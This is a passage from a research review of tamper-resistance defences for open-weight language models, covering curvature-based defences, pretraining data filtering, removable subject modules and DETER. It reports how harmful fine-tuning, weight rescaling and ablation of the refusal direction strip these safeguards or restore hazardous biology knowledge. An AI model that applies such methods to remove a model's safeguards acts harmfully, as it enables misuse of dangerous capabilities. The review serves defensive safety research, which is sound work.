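Rosati and colleagues write that their attack applies to any method that maximises training time for unsafe goals, but their proof covers only methods that slow training by raising curvature through the weights. When they examined older defences, including TAR and RepNoise, the weight matrices stretched vectors about as much as those of the undefended model. These defences must work in some other way, and Rosati and colleagues accept that their framework does not rule out such defences as a class.

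These defences seem to work by making the harmful loss so flat that each training step achieves almost nothing. This protection is fragile too. In one test, seven defended Llama models had not relearned hazardous biology after 510 steps. When Rosati and colleagues mildly increased the curvature of the loss, six of the seven reached an average score above 60 per cent, within an average of 23 to 196 steps. This is an experimental result, so a better way of flattening the loss might withstand the same attack.

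*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* argues that a defence needs both uneven curvature and flat ground. It points out that the usual bounds give a number of steps that is always enough, but don't prove that an attacker needs that many. In the example with two weights, an attacker whose goal depended only on the steep weight could reach that goal in one step, despite the curvature of 1,000.

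The paper derives a bound in the other direction, showing that training stays slow if curvature is very uneven and gradients remain small. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss and an attacker who uses all the training data at every step, neither of which is realistic for a language model. BECON, the defence built on this theory, slowed harmful fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B but did not prevent it. The share of harmful responses was 1 per cent after five passes through the harmful data, 27 per cent after 20, and 53 per cent after 100, close to the 55 and 56 per cent for TAR and RepNoise.

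Some premises of the limit theorem could also fail. An unusual architecture might contain parts other than weight matrices that can raise curvature without limit. An attacker might not realise why training fails, though SpecDef does not hide its changes. A defender might find a way to increase the computing resources needed to enlarge the model, and Rosati and colleagues suggest combining several defences for this purpose.

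Another gap in the theory that helps attackers is that it covers only training. Kuo and colleagues note that attackers are likely to start with methods that need no training. SpecDef preserves what each altered part of the model adds to the residual stream, so it should leave the refusal direction unchanged. Directional ablation would then work about as well as before, although the SpecDef experiments did not test this.

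### Why missing information is not enough

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that removing hazardous knowledge from a model does not guarantee that the knowledge will be slow to recover. Their example is a very small model that computes a × x, where the input x is either 1 or −1 and the right answer is x. If the developer releases it with a = 0, it always outputs 0, so its output contains no information about the right answer. Yet the loss is ½(a − 1)², whose slope at a = 0 is −1, so a single training step with a learning rate of 1 sets a to 1, and the model then always answers correctly.

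A model that computes a × b × x with a and b both set to zero also reveals nothing, but gradient descent never repairs it because changing either weight alone does not change the output. Recovery time therefore depends on how the outputs respond to changes in the weights, which is not captured by measuring the information in the released model.

The same paper tests this idea on the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained with and without hazardous biology. After 293 steps of fine-tuning, the filtered model answered 58.5 per cent of its training questions correctly, compared with 68.9 per cent for the unfiltered one. When the researchers rescaled the filtered model's weights before fine-tuning, in a way that left its outputs unchanged, it reached 69.3 per cent. They conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance to tampering.

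This conclusion goes further than the results. Rescaling raised the filtered model's score from 45 to 54 per cent on questions left out of the fine-tuning, which are a better test of recovered knowledge, but the unfiltered model scored 60. With only three runs each, the remaining gap is uncertain. The experiment does show that part of the filtered model's apparent resistance came from how its weights were scaled, which an attacker can easily change. O'Brien and colleagues describe filtering as useful "but not unbreakable".

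According to Rosati and colleagues, a guarantee would have to limit how much progress an attacker can make throughout every permitted attack. Nobody has proved such a limit for a full-size language model with fully open weights.

### Guarantees that restrict the attacker

Stronger claims are possible against an attacker who can do less. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) considers a release in which users can train most of a model, but the developer freezes, encrypts or otherwise protects a small part that is critical to safety. The paper excludes attackers who delete, bypass, replace or separately retrain that part, arguing that this takes far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. It assumes the attacker has one graphics processor and about a hundred harmful examples. The protection depends on these assumptions, and a model with an encrypted part is no longer fully open.

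Cryptographers usually define exactly what an attacker may do and what counts as a break before they call a system secure. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) applies this approach to TaylorMLP, a scheme for letting people run a model without learning its original weights. The paper describes ways to recover those weights, so the scheme lacks the security its developers informally claimed.

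Rosati and colleagues suggest looking to traditional security tools, such as hardware that verifies which software is running, or encryption that lets users compute certain results without seeing the weights. Tse and colleagues call research on mathematically verifiable safety limits promising, but note that nobody has demonstrated such limits on a frontier model. Tools like these would probably make a release less open, because they restrict what users can see or change.

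### Accidents and adversaries

Much like Qi and colleagues, Rosati and colleagues distinguish safety (against accidents) from security (against deliberate attacks). Their theorem rules out a security guarantee based on curvature. It matters much less for safety, because a hospital fine-tuning a model on its letters has no reason to make the model ten times larger to get around a protection.

SpecDef would stop that hospital from accidentally removing the model's refusals, but only by preventing it from fine-tuning the model at all. The hospital would probably switch to another model, so the distinction is more useful for defences that block only harmful training. Rosati and colleagues hope that later versions can tie curvature to particular kinds of data.

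BECON is closer to this goal. In one test, its developers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, of which four-fifths were mathematics problems and one-fifth were harmful. The BECON model then gave harmful responses to 3.7 per cent of malicious prompts, compared with 23.9 per cent for a model with ordinary safety training, and was also better at mathematics. Most of the benefit came from the flat ground, which alone reduced the figure to 10.4 per cent, while uneven curvature alone reduced it only to 20.1. However, the protection lowered the model's score on a test of school science from 76 to 72 per cent before any fine-tuning. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* also warns that the protection may weaken when the harmful examples differ greatly from those used to build the defence, and a company that picks up bad data by accident cannot control how much they differ.

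## Leaving hazardous knowledge out of pretraining

Developers can keep a model from learning hazardous knowledge by removing documents on the subject from its pretraining text, which is known as data filtering. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject. If the knowledge is merely suppressed, it is still in the weights, and fine-tuning only has to undo whatever blocks it. Fine-tuning on five examples about cybersecurity brought back most of Zephyr's biology knowledge. If a model had never learned that biology, five examples could teach it little more than they contain.

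An attacker who wants to teach a model the knowledge left out of its pretraining needs good training material as well as computing power. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, even though they are only a harmless stand-in for dangerous material, which they expect to be harder to assemble. But a filtered model still knows general biology, which helps it learn the rest, and Rosati, Carbo and colleagues proved that missing information does not in itself guarantee slow learning.

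### Training on filtered text

The main evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of a mixture with more scientific papers and instructions. One run took about five days on 128 data-centre processors.

Their filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from about 15,000 papers related to the WMDP biology questions. Documents containing at least two of these terms go to the second stage, where a small classifier labels them as hazardous or as ordinary biology. About 8 per cent of web documents reach the second stage, so building and running the filter added only 0.83 per cent to the training computation.

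The "strong" version of the filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document that the keywords flagged, which was 8.4 per cent of the web documents and 9.4 per cent of the final mixture. The "weak" version filtered the web documents in the same way but used the classifier on the final mixture, removing only 5.0 per cent of it. On a set of labelled documents, the keyword list caught 98 per cent of the hazardous ones, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Its terms include "coronaviruses" and "inactivated vaccine", so filtering by keywords alone also removes a good deal of ordinary medical text.

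The table shows the models' scores before any attack, in per cent. Guessing would score 25 on either biology test.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions that are hard to guess from the options | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Biology questions without visible options | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

O'Brien and colleagues found no overall loss of unrelated ability in the filtered models. They also checked whether these models did badly on biology only because they had seen fewer exam questions. After further training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice questions about other subjects, the weakly filtered and unfiltered models each gained just 2 points on the first biology test.

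They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them for two passes over 24,453 papers about hazardous biology, a total of 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. Two of the four attack runs changed all the weights, and the other two trained adapters. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, whereas earlier defences typically failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly defeated circuit breakers but did not change the filtered models' biology scores.

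Even 10,000 steps is not much. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. Their models were also weak by the standards of the time. Their unfiltered model scored 43 per cent on the first biology test, compared with 65 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, so there was less capability for the filter to prevent than there would be in a competitive model.

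### What the filtered models could still do

A model can use information it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary. Circuit breakers impaired the models' ability to use the summary, so combining them with filtering covered more attacks than either did alone. But when an attacker fine-tuned a model and also supplied the summary, every defence failed, including the combinations.

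O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who already has a hazardous document could read it themselves, so a model that needs the document may add little. It could help more if the person cannot understand the document, since a capable model can explain it and apply it to their situation. The provider of a closed model could make use of a filtered model's ability to work with documents it is given, by running the model for everyone and connecting it to a library of sensitive papers only for vetted users.

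O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching the models false biology. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers, once with errors that a non-expert would miss and once as near-nonsense built from school-level cell biology. Adding these texts to the final phase of training slightly slowed relearning on multiple-choice questions, but often raised the filtered models' biology scores on other tests.

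This is odd, because training on false facts should not teach a model true ones. The texts may have made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better. The rewriting also handled each paper separately, so the errors were not consistent from one paper to the next, whereas successful synthetic document fine-tuning usually repeats the same false claim across many documents.

### Why another test found much less resistance

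In tests by Rosati and colleagues, the strongly filtered model's score on WMDP-Bio rose from 41 to 62 per cent in an average of 126 training steps. The experiment behind the claim of resistance to 10,000 steps used different training material and different test questions, so the two results may not conflict.

| | *Deep Ignorance* | The later test |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning material | 24,453 biology papers | 1,020 WMDP-Bio questions |
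| Length of the attack | 10,000 steps, about 305 million tokens | At most 510 steps, or three passes through the questions |
| Test questions | 868 that are hard to guess, and 1,076 without visible options | 255 others from the full benchmark |
| Filtered model's score at the start | 35 and 24 per cent | 41 per cent |

The steps in the two tests also differ greatly in size. Each step in the later test covered six questions, so 126 steps amount to about 750 questions, less than one pass through the set. A step in *Deep Ignorance* covered up to 33,000 tokens of scientific text. The filtered model therefore learned to pass the exam from a fairly small number of exam questions, although training on a much larger amount of scientific text had not restored the knowledge.

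Part of the improvement probably reflects better guessing. The later test included the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which make up about a third of the benchmark. The strongly filtered model initially scored 49 per cent on these and 35 per cent on the rest. If fine-tuning raised the first figure to 90 per cent, about what Llama 3.1 8B scores, and left the second alone, the total would be

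0.32 × 90 + 0.68 × 35 ≈ 53 per cent.

On these assumptions, better guessing would account for a little over half of the rise from 41 to 62. The rest could come from subtler patterns in the answers or from biology the model learned. Questions from one benchmark cover related topics, so training on 1,020 of them may well teach the model some of the answers to the other 255.

The learning rate also matters. At the next lower rate that Rosati and colleagues tried, the filtered model had reached only 48 per cent when the test ended. *Deep Ignorance* used a rate between that rate and the higher one, so its rate was not simply one at which the model could not learn.

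Even in the later test, filtering lasted longer than any of the nine methods applied to finished models. At the highest rate, the slowest of the nine resulting models passed 60 per cent after an average of 66 steps, about half as many as the filtered model needed. However, all nine were versions of Llama, which was trained on far more text than the filtered model and may learn faster for that reason. A fair comparison needs the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*, but Rosati and colleagues report no results for it.

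Rosati, Carbo and colleagues later made that comparison. The filtered model learned more slowly, but it lost much of its advantage after they rescaled its weights. Filtering therefore seems to give modest protection against an attacker who has a few hundred good questions and answers, and much stronger protection against one who has only papers. Both experiments measured answers to short factual questions, so they don't show how soon a filtered model could give practical help with a weapon.

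### Keeping the knowledge in removable weights

Filtering has two drawbacks. It keeps the knowledge from all users, including vaccine researchers, and the model still learns in full from any hazardous documents the filter misses. Several recent methods instead train the model on the hazardous text but try to store what it learns in a small, separate set of weights. The developer can then delete those weights before publishing the model and keep a complete copy for vetted users.

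Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, call their version selective gradient masking. They reserve a few weights in each layer for the unwanted subject. When the model reads text labelled as belonging to that subject, training calculates an update for all the weights but applies only part of it:

(update to reserved weights, update to shared weights) → (update to reserved weights, 0).

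Training switches the reserved weights off for some text labelled harmless, so that the shared weights learn to work without them. Unlabelled text updates all the weights as usual. At the end of training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The method can still work when some labels are missing because of an effect called absorption. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject also tends to update them more strongly. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. When they left a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, about 144 million tokens, the finished model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. In effect, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled text had leaked into the shared weights. The leak also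 shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

In a more realistic test, they trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and used their method to remove its knowledge of biology. Fine-tuning took 350 steps to bring its predictions of biology text back to the level of an ordinary model. A model trained without the biology articles took 325 steps, and one trained without the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well took 350. A model that had undergone unlearning with RMU took only 50. The 350 steps contained about 92 million tokens of biology, roughly two-thirds of the amount in the ordinary model's pretraining, so the attacker had to repeat much of the original training on biology. Their method slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6 per cent.

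*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for each restricted subject: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and the programming language Lisp, which stands in for a company's private code. Each module is used only on text from its subject and, occasionally and at random, on general text. The shared weights also learn from some of the restricted text, so the separation is not absolute.

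They express the results as a compute ratio:

compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to predict a subject equally well / its full training.

A ratio of 1 means that the model performs as well on the subject as the ordinary model does, and 0.6 means that it performs as well as the ordinary model did 60 per cent of the way through training. With complete labels, GRAM closely matched filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. When half the labels were missing, GRAM removed considerably more knowledge, with an average ratio for removed subjects of 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. GRAM also produced every combination of subjects from a single training run, whereas filtering needed a separate run for each of the five combinations tested.

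Roland and colleagues tested a simpler approach. They trained a model on filtered text and then added each restricted subject through a low-rank adapter, which a developer could keep private. This matched GRAM when the labels were complete, but was no better than filtering when half the labels were missing. Performance also generally fell when several adapters were active together.

Both studies measured how well models predict text, not whether they could carry out dangerous tasks. Neither tested the effect of later training the model to be an assistant, which Roland and colleagues warn could weaken the separation. Their fine-tuning attack used only about half a million tokens. Like filtering, these methods would probably not stop a model from using hazardous text in its prompt.

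### Suppressing a subject as the model learns

Glarou and Jaggi combine filtering with repeated unlearning during pretraining. They removed medical text from the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, their method, DETER, takes one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed text, which makes the model worse at predicting medical documents. Gradient ascent can severely damage a finished model, but here the ordinary training between these steps may repair most of the unintended damage.

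They counted how many tokens of medical papers a model had to read before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. Their smallest model, with 113 million parameters, needed 0.13 million tokens with filtering alone and 0.39 million with DETER. The largest, with about 1 billion parameters, needed 0.10 million and 2.09 million, so DETER's advantage grew from three times to about twenty. DETER somewhat harmed the model's knowledge of biology, the closest subject they wanted to keep, but far less than it harmed its knowledge of medicine.

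The trend is promising, but 2 million tokens is only about 0.01 per cent of the largest model's pretraining data, and less than 1 per cent of the text used to attack the models in *Deep Ignorance*. The result for filtering alone is more striking, since a model trained with a fifth of its text filtered out caught up after 100,000 tokens. It may have caught up so fast partly because the test was predicting medical papers, which depends in part on style and layout that a model can learn quickly. A model can therefore catch up on prediction without learning all the missing medicine. On tests of medical knowledge, the DETER model was still behind the filtered one at the end of a longer attack.

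### Filtering by large developers

Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all mentioned efforts to filter harmful material from their pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed these statements in 2025 and found no precise details of what the companies had removed, how, or how they had checked the result.

Even a published test score can be hard to interpret. Suppose a model scores 35 per cent on a hacking test, and its successor would score 90 but scores 80 because the developer removed cyberattack material from its training data. Removing the material doubled the failure rate, which could matter if the extra failures are on the hardest attacks. But the filtered model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor, perhaps because it is better at programming and at working through long tasks, abilities the developer would not want to remove. The scores are also weak evidence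 of resistance to tampering, because an attacker could fine-tune the published weights on the kind of material the developer left out.

### Harms that filtering does not reach

Filtering suits knowledge that is precise and appears in relatively few documents, such as the properties of a particular virus. It is less suited to hacking, which requires some specialist facts but also the ability to read code, find mistakes and try again after a failure. A model can learn these skills from ordinary software.

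Persuasion is harder still to filter out. Advertisements, speeches, novels and everyday arguments show how people change each other's minds, and a model trained on none of them would write poorly. Deception is similarly hard to filter out, since history and fiction contain examples of lying, and a model needs these examples to recognise fraud.

Filtering also works poorly against general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested two models with 1.7 billion parameters from an earlier project by Maini and colleagues, one of which was trained on text with toxic and harmful content filtered out. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than the unfiltered one, and it was much easier to lead into harmful answers by putting examples of such answers in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that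 a model can adopt a tendency without precise knowledge, so an attacker has little to teach it even after the documents are removed. Maini and colleagues had offered a different explanation, that models sometimes need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. Both explanations could be true, and results from two small models are not enough to choose between them.

Some subjects are both dangerous and useful, and no filter can completely separate the dangerous knowledge from the useful knowledge. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that their removable modules have the same problem. A hospital that downloads a model without virology may get worse answers about ordinary infections, and could restore the knowledge only through the same kind of training an attacker would use.

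Developers also have to filter the data before they train the model. If they discover a new danger after release, they cannot filter it out of the copies already in circulation, and retraining a large model for each new concern would be very expensive. Leaving hazardous biology out of one open-weight model's training data also does little to stop an attacker who can download an equally capable model trained on it.
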